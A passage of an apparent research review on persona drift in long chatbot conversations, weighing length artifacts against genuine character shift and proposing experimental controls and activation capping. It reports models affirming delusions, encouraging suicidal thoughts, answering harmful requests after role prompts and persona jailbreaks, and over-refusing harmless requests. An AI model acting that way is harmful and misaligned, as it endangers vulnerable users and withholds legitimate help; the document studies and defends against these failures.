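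If persona scores respond to both character and style, the curves for each domain probably reflect both. A reply to a grieving user should be gentler and less technical than a reply about a software bug, which could lower the score from the first turn onward. The score could also change over the conversation if the user became more open about the grief and the replies adapted, even if the model would still refuse a harmful request exactly as before.

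### Real users and other models

Lu and colleagues say that simulated conversations probably differ from real ones and recommend repeating the experiment with human users. They tested only open-weight models without reasoning, none of them frontier models. Beckmann and Butlin reproduced the drift, but they used a model and a conversation from the original study, so their result doesn't address either limitation.

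Suitable transcripts from real users do exist. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots, in which the chatbot might, for example, claim to be sentient or profess love for the user. The study built 589 distinct conversation histories from these transcripts and tested how current models continued them. The models still showed behaviors characteristic of these spirals, but the study measured only what they wrote, so it can't show whether their persona scores fell.

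Assistant Axis scores for the conversations of the 18 people who reported harmful experiences would not depend on a simulated user or an instruction to evoke interesting behavior. However, these people are unlikely to be typical of users who talk to chatbots about their feelings, so a fair estimate of how often drift occurs would also require long conversations that ended well.

### Low scores and harmful answers

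Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether persona scores are connected to behavior. They combined 275 role prompts with 10 unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges with a wide range of persona scores. They followed each exchange with 440 harmful requests, such as a request for ransomware strategies, and calculated how often the model gave a harmful answer.

The lower the first reply's score, the more often the model answered the second message harmfully. The correlation was moderate, with an absolute value of r between 0.39 and 0.52, so the score accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the role. Angels and demons were at a similar distance from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers.

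Every conversation in this test was short, so differences in the number of turns can't explain the correlation. The short conversations also provide little evidence about low scores that develop over 15 turns. The scores varied because the researchers had told the model to play different characters. Each role prompt was still in the context when the harmful request arrived, so it could have caused both the low score and the harmful answer. A reply at turn 15 of a conversation about grief might score equally low because of its gentle style or late position, and we can't infer from the correlation how the model in that conversation would respond to a request for ransomware.

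The case studies provide some evidence about behavior in longer conversations. In the conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen first hedged about whether it was aware. As the score fell, it started to affirm the user's theories, and it continued after the user mentioned that family members were worried. Llama 3.3 70B, talking to a simulated user in distress, was cautious at first but later claimed a special bond with the user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Failures this serious make it unlikely that the fall in score was purely a measurement artifact in either conversation.

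These conversations still don't show that their length or earlier content caused the harmful replies. The users' messages also became more extreme, and a model might have answered the last message just as badly at turn 1. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversations with activation capping, the models hedged more and encouraged contact with other people. This is good evidence that pushing activations toward the Assistant improves behavior in a long conversation, but the push could help regardless of what had lowered the score.

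## Experiments that edit past replies or add earlier messages

Researchers can test whether a bad reply at turn 15 comes from the latest message or from the conversation before it by keeping that message and changing the history. The experiments in this section replace a model's past replies, add earlier messages, or ask the same test questions after dialogues of different lengths. They all measure behavior rather than persona scores.

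### Replacing the model's earlier replies

A chatbot's replies become part of the context for its later ones, so an early mistake can lead to others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much this matters by taking finished conversations and replacing the replies. (This is a different team from the Li and colleagues who studied attention to system prompts.)

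The conversations came from a benchmark of 627 tasks in six families: function calls, code, database queries, math problems, table descriptions and summaries. In one version, the user gave the whole task in a single message. In the other, a simulated user revealed it in pieces over several turns. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. All five scored lower when the task arrived in pieces, with drops of 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1.

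The researchers then kept the user's messages from the piecemeal conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovers only about a seventh of the average loss.

This small average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the edit turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls. They fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. DeepSeek's average fell by 0.149.

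Some of these reversals would probably have happened without any edit, since a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. Li and colleagues compared each edited run with the original run, not with a fresh run using the original replies. This shouldn't bias the average much, because chance improvements and declines roughly cancel over thousands of conversations, but it does inflate the number of rescued and spoiled conversations.

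Replacing a 400-word reply with one word removes what the reply said, but it also shortens the context. The user's messages end up closer to the final answer, and the model's attention is spread over less text. To separate these effects, the researchers also tried replacing the reply with "Acknowledged" repeated to the original word count. With the length restored, the gain should disappear if it came from a shorter context and remain if it came from removing what the replies said.

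For this comparison, they chose 300 candidate conversations, ten for each combination of model and task family, before seeing any length-matched results. Of these, 264 gave valid outcomes. The short replacement raised the average score by 0.069 and the length-matched one by 0.068. The content of the original replies had therefore lowered scores in these conversations, and their length had no detectable effect.

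The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two replacements runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still account for about half of the gain. The conversations were also short. The researchers replaced fewer than five replies per conversation on average, and no reply could exceed 1,000 tokens, so a length effect that appears only after tens of thousands of tokens would not show up.

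In another experiment, the researchers took 237 conversations in which the piecemeal version had gone worse, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite all the later ones. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit improved the final score. That figure is probably too high, because each conversation had about six edits, and a conversation chosen for going badly has more room to improve by luck. When the researchers repeated 60 edits that had produced large effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

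An edit's distance from the final message had almost no correlation with its effect (−0.005). Attention dilution should make early replies matter less, but editing an early reply also changes the replies that follow, so its influence can reach the end of the conversation through them. In Xiang's experiments, a prompt's language persisted in the same way after its direct influence had faded.

### Carrying over mistakes

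In real conversations, models also repeat things from their earlier replies that they should have dropped. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for this in 150 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A judge model flagged about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies for this. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the model introduced a bug by carrying over a setting from the old method.

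The researchers then replaced all the past replies with unrelated text of the same length, using Wikipedia passages or, for code problems, random Python code. They did this for the three most common kinds of carry-over, which had 39, 30 and 27 flagged cases, and every case disappeared.

This rules out the idea that any long context would produce the same mistakes, but the result was almost guaranteed because a model can't carry over a false claim about a novel if the reply that made the claim is gone. The researchers also retested only replies that the judge had already flagged, so any false alarms were likely to disappear too. The experiment doesn't show whether the filler caused problems that the judge didn't check for.

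In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the filler in its earlier replies, calling it "unrelated garbage text" and evidently treating it as its own writing. Neutral filler in the Assistant's turns may therefore affect a persona score, because it makes the Assistant appear to have been behaving strangely.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated length from content more cleanly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model looked up the number for a new word and added it to a running total. The researchers then wrote artificial histories in which they controlled how many of the model's past answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

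Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which is a length effect. It dropped further when the history contained more errors. Since the number of turns and the format stayed the same, this further drop came from the content of the past answers. The researchers call it self-conditioning. Larger models were not less prone to it, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

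The effect of context length may depend on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the model could still update a counter by adding 1 under conditions where it failed to keep a correct running total. A model might likewise stay in character on easy questions but not on difficult ones at the same context length.

### Adding earlier messages from the same conversation

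The experiments above concern mistakes, which are only loosely related to character. *DelusionEval*, the study of real delusional spirals, is closer to persona drift. Its main test gives a model excerpts of up to 20 messages from the users' conversations. A judge model then checks the model's next reply for one of 16 behaviors.

To study the effect of context, the researchers tested GPT-5.4 on excerpts preceded by up to 400 additional messages from the same conversation. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the additional messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them. With the additional messages, it also showed more delusional behavior and discouraged violence less often.

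The excerpt stayed the same, so the latest message can't explain these changes. The researchers also favored excerpts that made sense on their own, which makes it less likely that the model just needed the earlier messages to understand them.

The added messages made the context longer, but they also contained more of the delusional conversation. The researchers tried to separate context depth from one part of that content, the behavior of the earlier replies, with a regression for each category:

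rate = a + b × (added messages / 100) + c × (share of earlier replies showing the behavior / 0.1)

Here b is the change for every 100 messages added while the share stays constant, and c is the change for every 10-point increase in the share. The estimate of b was about 6 percentage points for relationship behaviors such as professing love, 4 for delusional behaviors and −4 for discouraging harm. It was indistinguishable from zero for sycophancy and facilitating harm. The researchers conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of the accumulated replies.

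The regression doesn't establish this, because it controls for the share of earlier replies that showed the behavior but not the number. Suppose 5 of the 10 earlier replies in an excerpt claim sentience. The researchers then add 200 messages, including 100 replies, 50 of which also claim sentience. The share is still 50%, so any change counts as an effect of depth in the regression. But the context now contains 55 examples instead of 5, which could have caused the change.

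The regression also leaves out what users wrote. Apart from any effect of length, hundreds of messages about a divine mission could shift a model's character by making it more willing to endorse the mission, even if none of its earlier replies had.

The points for deeper contexts come only from excerpts with enough earlier messages, and excerpts from long conversations may differ from the rest. The researchers removed this problem for two outcomes, delusional behavior and discouraging violence, by repeating the analysis with a constant set of excerpts.

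Adding 350 messages from an ordinary conversation with the same turn lengths would give a much better estimate of the length effect. If GPT-5.4 still failed to discourage self-harm in about 41% of replies, length alone would be enough to explain the increase. If the rate stayed near 30%, the cause would have to be something in the original messages. *DelusionEval* has no length-matched control, so its results show that a longer history of this kind makes several behaviors worse, but not why.

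### Assigned characters over 100 rounds

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested much longer conversations. They used system prompts to have each model play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the office manager Michael Scott, and added a baseline with no character. The seven models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash.

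Each model took part in two kinds of dialogue, both over 100 rounds long. In one, an interviewer asked about the character's life and opinions. In the other, the user asked for everyday things such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The longest dialogues reached 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model.

The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked a fixed set of test questions after each cut, so the questions at round 100 were the same as those before the dialogue began. They also used two versions of each dialogue, with the user's questions in different orders, to keep any one order from determining the results.

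The models drifted from their characters in both kinds of dialogue. Ratings of their replies were significantly worse than at the start only in the final rounds of the interviews, but from round 7 onward in the practical dialogues. On a personality questionnaire, the models moved away from their characters' known traits and toward the baseline's. By the end, a program that searches for word patterns distinguishing the characters from the baseline found 41% fewer of them.

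Losing the character sometimes improved other behavior. Before the dialogue, models playing a character complied with harmful requests more often than the baseline did. As the dialogue went on, they refused more of these requests and approached the baseline rate. In the interviews, however, they also became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Instruction following changed less consistently. Answers to general instructions improved toward the baseline's quality after interviews, but after practical dialogues they improved at first and then got worse. On a stricter test of whether answers met exact constraints, such as using four different conjunctions, most changes were not statistically significant.

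A model that drifts back to its default character should score higher on the Assistant Axis, whereas Lu and colleagues recorded falling scores. Long conversations evidently don't push every model away from the Assistant.

*Persistent Personas?* only partly controls for length. When the researchers plotted the results against the number of tokens instead of rounds, the two kinds of dialogue still differed, so the differences must come at least partly from content. But the study didn't include a dialogue of neutral filler, so we can't tell how much of the decline common to both kinds would have occurred in any context of the same length.

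Answers to the test questions about the characters' lives and expertise provide the best evidence for a generic length effect. They got worse in both kinds of dialogue, with no significant difference between the two, as we'd expect if the character description lost influence as the context grew, whatever the subject. Content had a clearer effect on the personality questionnaire, where practical dialogues brought the models significantly closer to the baseline than interviews did.

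In late rounds of the practical dialogues, baseline models without a character also got worse at following general instructions, so losing a character can't explain their decline. The length of the dialogues could be the cause, but Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the frequent changes of topic may have distracted the models.

### Whether copying explains the drift

The table compares the evidence on length and content.

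| Study | Change to the history | Evidence on length | Evidence on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Neutral text in place of earlier replies | No detectable effect in short conversations | Removing what the replies said raised scores on average |
| Huang and colleagues | Unrelated text in place of earlier replies | Length alone did not reproduce the flagged mistakes | All flagged mistakes disappeared |
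| Sinha and colleagues | Different error rates at the same turn | Accuracy fell even with a perfect history | Past errors lowered it further |
| *DelusionEval* | Up to 400 more messages from the same conversation | Several behaviors got worse, but content also changed | No separate estimate of its full effect |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Dialogues of ten different lengths | Characters faded in both kinds of dialogue | The kinds still differed at equal token counts |

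Models copying their earlier replies could explain some of these results. Copying is the most likely explanation for the carried-over mistakes and for the effect of past errors on the running total. It could also explain much of the change in *DelusionEval*, where the earlier replies contained many examples of the behaviors that became more common. Most of those replies came from GPT-4o, so GPT-5.4 would have been copying mostly another model's replies, which had been placed in its own turns.

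But copying can't explain why assigned characters fade. The early replies in those dialogues were in character, so a model that only copied them would still sound like Lestat at round 100. Something else must weaken the character first, such as the system prompt losing influence or requests that give the model little chance to play the character. Copying might explain why the interviews slowed the decline. Each answer about Lestat's life gave the model another example of the character to copy, while a shortbread recipe probably gave it much less.

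In Lu and colleagues' conversations, too, copying could at most keep a model out of character after a first slip. Researchers could test whether it does by replacing the out-of-character replies with Assistant-like ones of the same length and seeing whether the next reply is back in character.

### What an activation version would need

Li and colleagues ran a preliminary version of this kind of experiment on activations. In Qwen3-14B, they recorded the residual stream at the last text token of each user message after a given reply, once with the original history and once with that reply replaced. They measured the difference between the two activations as one minus their cosine similarity.

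In comparisons within the same conversation, edits that improved the final answer changed the activations slightly more than edits that had no effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, the edits that had no effect changed the activations more, because the two groups contained different mixes of tasks. Attention to the edited reply didn't distinguish the two groups. The researchers didn't project the activations onto a persona direction, so these results measure how far the activations moved but not whether they moved toward or away from the Assistant.

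Running these experiments with activation measurements would need a model with accessible weights and a persona direction that works at the tokens being measured. The original and edited histories should have the same number of tokens, not just the same number of words, so that the final reply starts at the same position in both and any effect of position cancels out.

Suppose a grieving user's last message produces a persona score of 34 when sent alone and 26 at the end of a long conversation. Replacing each earlier reply with one word gives 33, and replacing them with neutral text of the original length gives 31. The content of the replies then accounts for 5 points of the 8-point fall (from 31 to 26), and their length accounts for 2 (from 33 to 31). The remaining point (from 34 to 33) comes from the earlier user messages and the one-word replies. This assumes that the neutral text affects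 the score only through its length, which is doubtful if the conversation shows the model answering a grieving user with "Acknowledged" 300 times.

The model may also word its final reply differently under each history, and this difference in style could change the score. Researchers could avoid this by running the same fixed reply through the model after every version of the history, so that only the earlier text differs. They would still need the model to write its own replies to a fixed set of test questions, such as the identity probes in *ContextEcho*, to see whether a change in the score came with a change in behavior.

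## A set of controls for separating character shift from length effects

A researcher with an open-weight model can look for the cause of a falling persona score by changing one thing in the conversation at a time and rescoring it. Most of the necessary controls already exist in studies of behavior, steering or exam accuracy, but nobody appears to have combined them for a persona score.

Suppose a researcher has 100 therapy-like conversations with Qwen 3 32B, each 15 turns long. The final exchange is the user's last message and the model's reply, and the history is the 14 exchanges before it. The table lists what each control would hold fixed, what it would vary, and who has done something similar.

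| Control | Held fixed | Varied | Closest published work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched neutral chat | Tokens, turns, final exchange | What the history says | *ContextEcho*, for behavior |
| Shuffled history | All exchanges, total length, final exchange | Order of the earlier exchanges | *ContextEcho*, for behavior |
| Fresh context | Final exchange | Whether there is a history | *DelusionEval*, for behavior |
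| Identical reply | Text of the reply | The history | Xiang, for whole activations |
| Placebo directions | Text and activations | Direction of projection | Steering studies |
| Position gap | Text and number of tokens | Distance from the history | Du and colleagues and Liu, for accuracy |

The researcher should save the norm and cosine of each activation as well as the projection, because the projection alone can mislead. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026), when models were told not to think about a concept, the cosine with the concept's direction still rose above its baseline in later layers. The norms fell at the same time, which brought the projection back toward its baseline.

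### Changing the history

A matched neutral chat replaces the history with a conversation about a neutral topic, such as recipes, that has the same number of turns and as many tokens in each message. The grieving user's last message then follows 14 exchanges about cooking. None of Lu and colleagues' four domains paired a neutral history with a message like this.

The filler and the real session should match in length as counted in the model's own tokens. *ContextEcho* used lorem ipsum-style filler that matched the real session in characters and turns. Such filler usually takes more tokens than English text with the same number of characters, so the final replies would sit at different positions. This difference is unlikely to explain the benchmark's main result. On a scale from 0 to 3 for Assistant-like manner, a model's answers averaged 0.72 points lower after one long coding session than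 after the filler, and the gap was present at the earliest point measured.

A neutral chat can have effects of its own. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* reports that when two copies of a model discussed a topic in neutral roles, their replies still moved toward a region typical of that model. Practical questions can also raise a persona score, as they did in the insider-trading conversation, and this could hide a drop caused by length. The researcher should use several neutral topics and, if the results differ, report the length effect as a range.

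The shuffled history puts the 14 earlier exchanges in random order, with each user message still attached to its reply. If the score falls as far as it did in the original order, that would show that order matters little. Content could still matter, because a shuffled conversation about grief is still about grief. In *ContextEcho*, shuffled sessions and unrelated coding sessions changed the model's manner about as much as the original session did.

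Shuffling stops the conversation from building up gradually, leaves some replies making no sense, and probably moves the most intense messages, which often come late, farther from the final exchange. Any of these changes could explain why the shuffled score falls less, if it does. The researcher can test the last explanation by leaving the three exchanges before the final one in place and shuffling only the earlier ones.

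Moving the final exchange to a fresh context removes the history and provides a baseline. If the score is already low there, the last exchange is enough to explain it without drift. However, a message like "I told her what you said and she hung up" is hard to interpret on its own. The reply would also start within the first hundred tokens or so, where position has its largest measured effects. Adding one short neutral exchange before it would reduce the position effect.

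### Scoring the same reply after every history

The researcher should also run the same reply through the model after every history, as Xiang did with Wikipedia passages, so that differences in wording don't affect the score.

Two of Xiang's precautions are worth copying. In some runs, Xiang added the same token to the start of both prompts, because the first token is often an attention sink and could otherwise cause a difference by itself. For each pair of prompts, Xiang also averaged the differences over eight passages from public text collections, because part of a prompt's effect depends on the passage that follows. For a persona score, this would mean scoring several replies to the same last message.

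Using the same reply in every context hides any drift that shows up in the model's choice of words. The reply may also seem out of place after some histories. To address both problems, the researcher can take the reply the model wrote in a fresh context and the one it wrote after the long conversation, then score each reply in both contexts. If the late reply scores lower than the fresh one in both contexts, its wording contributes to the drop, and if both replies score lower after the long conversation, the history does too.

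### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. They are scores for the same final reply after different histories.

| History | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None (fresh context) | 40 | 0 |
| Matched neutral chat | 32 | 8 |
| Shuffled therapy chat | 14 | 26 |
| Original therapy chat | 10 | 30 |

The neutral chat has the length of the therapy chat without its content, the shuffled version adds the content, and the original adds the order. If these effects simply add up, the fall of 30 points consists of

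length: 8

content in any order: 26 − 8 = 18

order: 30 − 26 = 4

A generic length effect would then explain 27% of the fall.

This calculation assumes that length lowers the score by 8 points whatever the conversation is about. To test that, the researcher can put four exchanges before the final one, either neutral or emotional, and then add ten neutral exchanges in front of those four. The emotional exchanges stay equally close to the final reply in the short and long versions. Suppose that the score falls by these amounts, which are also invented:

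| The four exchanges before the final one | With nothing before them | With ten neutral exchanges before them |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 8 |
| Emotional | 8 | 22 |

The ten extra exchanges lower the score by 6 points in the neutral case and by 14 in the emotional case. If the effects of length and content were additive, the long emotional context would lower the score by 14 points (6 from length and 8 from content) instead of 22. The other 8 points are an interaction, which occurs only when the context is both long and emotional.

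Those 8 points depend on both length and content. A neutral conversation of the same length doesn't produce them, so they aren't part of the generic length effect, but shortening the conversation would still remove them. With an interaction like this, some of the 18 points attributed to content in the first table would also depend on length.

Even the 8 points attributed to length may include an interaction between length and the emotional content of the final exchange. The researcher can check by putting a neutral final exchange after the same neutral history. If this exchange scores only 2 points lower there than in a fresh context, the other 6 points depend on what the user said last.

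### Placebo directions

A fall along the Assistant Axis might be part of a broader change that also appears along many other directions. Researchers can check this by projecting the same activations onto unrelated directions as placebos.

The placebo directions should have about as much variance as the axis across a set of ordinary replies. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a completely random direction will usually have little variance and be too weak a comparison. One option is to draw random combinations of the leading principal components and keep those whose variance is within 10% of the axis's. The sign of a placebo direction is arbitrary, so only the size of the change along it matters.

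Steering studies, which add a direction to a model's activations to change its behavior, already use placebos. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared real steering directions with three kinds of placebo: directions of the same norm, directions built from shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated text as much as the real ones did. The real directions changed the target behavior by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of placebo had effects near zero.

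A placebo can overlap with the direction it is supposed to test. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this overlap for a direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, comparing the direction with 320 placebos of each of three kinds.

| Placebo | Standard deviation of its cosine with the real direction | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 0.014 | 0% |
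| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 7.8% |
| Built from the same examples with labels swapped at random | 0.58 | 25.3% |

The real direction is the average of the differences between paired examples. Each placebo direction is computed the same way after randomly swapping the labels within some pairs, which reverses their differences. The reversed differences cancel some of the others, but if most differences lie along one line, the average still tends to lie along that line, pointing one way or the other. Once rescaled, a placebo can therefore closely resemble the real direction. Placebos that overlapped more with the real direction also had larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

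A placebo that overlaps with the Assistant Axis would fall along with it, making a persona-specific change look like a general one. If u is the axis and w is the placebo, both of length one, the researcher can remove the overlap with

w − (w · u)u

and rescale the result to length one. This can change the variance, so it has to come before the variance check. Scores along the two directions may still be correlated, since a conversation about grief can change many things about the activations at once. For this reason, the placebo test is easiest to interpret in neutral chats. If the axis falls by 8 points there and placebos typically move by 7, the fall isn't specific to persona.

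The number of placebo directions limits how strong the evidence can be. If the score changes more along the axis than along any of 20 placebo directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05. With 320, it is about 0.003. Even then, the average activation at late positions might lie along the axis, so a drop in score specific to the axis could still be an effect of position.

### Changing positions without changing the text

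Rotary encoding makes attention scores depend only on the distance between two tokens, so adding the same constant c to every position should change nothing:

(n + c) − (m + c) = n − m

All attention scores in the first layer stay the same, so the second layer receives the same activations as before. The same reasoning applies to every later layer, so the persona score can't change.

In practice, rounding can slightly change attention when all positions shift by a constant. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 2 7B on 50 texts of 4,096 tokens, shifting all positions by up to 2,000. The shift had no effect on attention with 32-bit numbers. With bfloat16, a 16-bit format precise to only two or three significant digits, attention changed slightly, mostly because of the first token. In a separate test, the error in the first token's attention scores grew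 with the length of the text. If a constant shift changes the persona score, the researcher should check for rounding or software errors before attributing the change to the conversation.

To test the effect of distance, the researcher can shift the position indices of the final exchange only. Suppose the history occupies positions 1 to 12,000 and the final exchange occupies 12,001 to 12,400. Adding 20,000 to each position in the final exchange moves it farther from the history without adding tokens, so the test separates the effect of distance from the dilution of attention that extra tokens cause.

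However, such gaps are unfamiliar to the model, as Liu objected in the case of retrieval. Gaps did less damage on the MMLU exam than on retrieval. Hiding about 4,000 tokens of neutral text lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's MMLU score by 5.2 points, compared with 1.6 when the text was visible. The effect also varies between models, since a gap hurt retrieval less in a smaller model from the same family.

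An unfamiliar gap should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of distance. If the persona score falls after a gap, the researcher should therefore check whether 20,000 tokens of visible neutral text have the same effect. The result is more informative if the score does not fall after the gap, because distance alone is then unlikely to explain the drift.

### Conversations as the unit of analysis

The 100 conversations contain 1,500 replies, but replies from the same conversation tend to have similar scores. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then k replies carry as much information about the average score as

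k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, 15 replies are worth about 1.9 independent ones, so all 1,500 are worth about 188. An analysis that treats them as independent makes the standard error of the average too small by a factor of 2.8.

The simplest solution is to subtract one version's score from the other's for each conversation and analyze the 100 differences. For a confidence interval, the researcher can repeatedly draw 100 conversations at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each one together. Li and colleagues did this when they replaced past replies one at a time. They first averaged the effects within each conversation, so that conversations with more replies didn't get more weight.

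A confidence interval reflects only the variation in whatever was resampled. *ContextEcho* compared 23 models on one representative session and resampled positions within it, so its intervals can't show how much the results would differ in another session. Lu and colleagues' 100 conversations per domain came from only five fictional users, so a similar study should also check that its result doesn't depend on any one user.

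Token count belongs in the analysis as a covariate, which is a variable that the model adjusts for. If the researcher scores therapy and neutral conversations at several lengths, a suitable model is

score = a + b × tokens + c × therapy + d × (tokens × therapy) + conversation effect + error

where "tokens" is the number of tokens before the reply and "therapy" is 1 for therapy histories and 0 for neutral ones. The coefficient b is the effect of each extra token in neutral conversations, and d is the additional effect in therapy conversations. The conversation effect allows each conversation to have its own overall level. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, did the same for each test question when they studied how stored facts about a user change a model's reasoning. Leins and colleagues subtracted each conversation's first score instead, as a check, and their main conclusions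 about how fast personas drifted didn't change.

Adjusting for length can remove part of a real effect if the change of character itself makes the text longer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that giving models a persona made their replies longer, so it treats length as a mediator, a step through which the persona may act, rather than an outside influence to subtract. A model that leaves the Assistant character might also start writing long replies, which would then fill the context. Fixed histories avoid this problem because the researcher sets their length.

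The researcher should choose the layer and the placebo directions before looking at the test conversations. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets a similar rule for steering, requiring separate data for selecting a direction and testing it.

Another useful control is a history known to change the model's character, such as a successful role-play jailbreak. Fang and colleagues checked their measure in this way and found that disclosures of major life events raised it by 78% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% in Qwen3-4B, while meaningless additions such as extra punctuation had no significant effect. If the jailbreak doesn't lower the persona score, the measurement isn't sensitive enough, and an unchanged score on other histories is little evidence that the character is stable.

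### Checking behavior

Only a behavioral test can show whether a length effect is also a measurement artifact. After each history, the researcher should copy the conversation, ask one test question in the copy and then discard the copy. *ContextEcho* uses this method so that the questions can't influence each other or the original conversation. Its judge model receives only the question and the answer, not the history that came before.

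The choice of question matters because the latest message strongly influences the persona score. A sudden question about programming might bring the model back into character and hide a change that the grieving user would have noticed. The researcher should include some questions that continue the conversation, such as asking for advice on cutting off contact with friends, along with questions about identity and harmful requests. The model needs to answer each question several times because its answers vary.

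### Calibrating activation capping by position

Activation capping depends on what a low score means, because it pushes the model toward the Assistant whenever the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − u · min(h · u − τ, 0)

Lu and colleagues computed the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of projections over 912,000 replies and set the capping threshold τ at the 25th because it best balanced safety and capability. Capping at this threshold reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

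The 25th percentile was also close to the default Assistant's average projection, so even a small effect of position could make the cap intervene much more. Suppose token projections are normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 4, and τ is 40. The cap then changes half of the tokens, and the average correction over all tokens is 1.6. If position lowers every projection by 4 late in the conversation, the cap changes 84% of the tokens and the average correction rises to 4.3, almost three times as large, even if the model's character has stayed the same.

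One untested solution is to let the threshold vary with position:

τ(t) = τ + m(t) − m(0)

Here m(t) is the average projection of in-character replies at position t in neutral chats, and m(0) is the average for similar replies near the start of a context. If the average falls from 40 to 36, the threshold also falls by 4. This adjustment seems worth trying because the alarm thresholds that Kramár and colleagues derived from short prompts often failed on long ones.

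Lowering the threshold makes sense only if the behavioral check finds no change in neutral chats. If the model does act less like the Assistant after a long conversation about recipes, a lower threshold would let that change through. The same would happen if the model had drifted out of character in the neutral chats used to calculate m(t).

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a separate minimum cosine for each layer instead of a minimum projection. With a cosine threshold, a shrinking norm would not trigger the cap, but a shift in the average activation along the axis still could.

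The type of token may also matter. Lu and colleagues capped every token, including the user's, although they based the threshold on replies. Beckmann and Butlin's test on a single conversation suggests that capping only the model's own tokens may be enough.

### What different results would suggest

In the table, "neutral" and "therapy" refer to the history before the final exchange, and falls are relative to a fresh context.

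| Pattern in the scores | Test answers | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Already low in a fresh context, with no further fall | Any | The last exchange, not drift |
| Equal falls after neutral and therapy histories | Unchanged | Measurement artifact caused by length |
| Equal falls after neutral and therapy histories | Change equally | Generic length effect on behavior |
| Much larger fall after therapy, even with an identical reply | Change more after therapy | Character shift |
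| Much larger fall after therapy, even with an identical reply | Unchanged | Measurement artifact caused by subject matter |
| Fall after therapy only when the model writes its own reply | Unchanged | Style of the reply |
| Large fall after therapy only when the history is long | Change only when it is long | Interaction between length and content |
| Smaller fall after shuffling | Change less after shuffling | Gradual escalation, or intense messages close to the end |
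| Placebo directions move as much as the axis in neutral chats | Unchanged | General change in activations |
| Fall after a position gap but not after visible neutral text | Any | Unfamiliar positions, not ordinary length |
| No fall | Change after therapy | Change in behavior that the axis doesn't capture |
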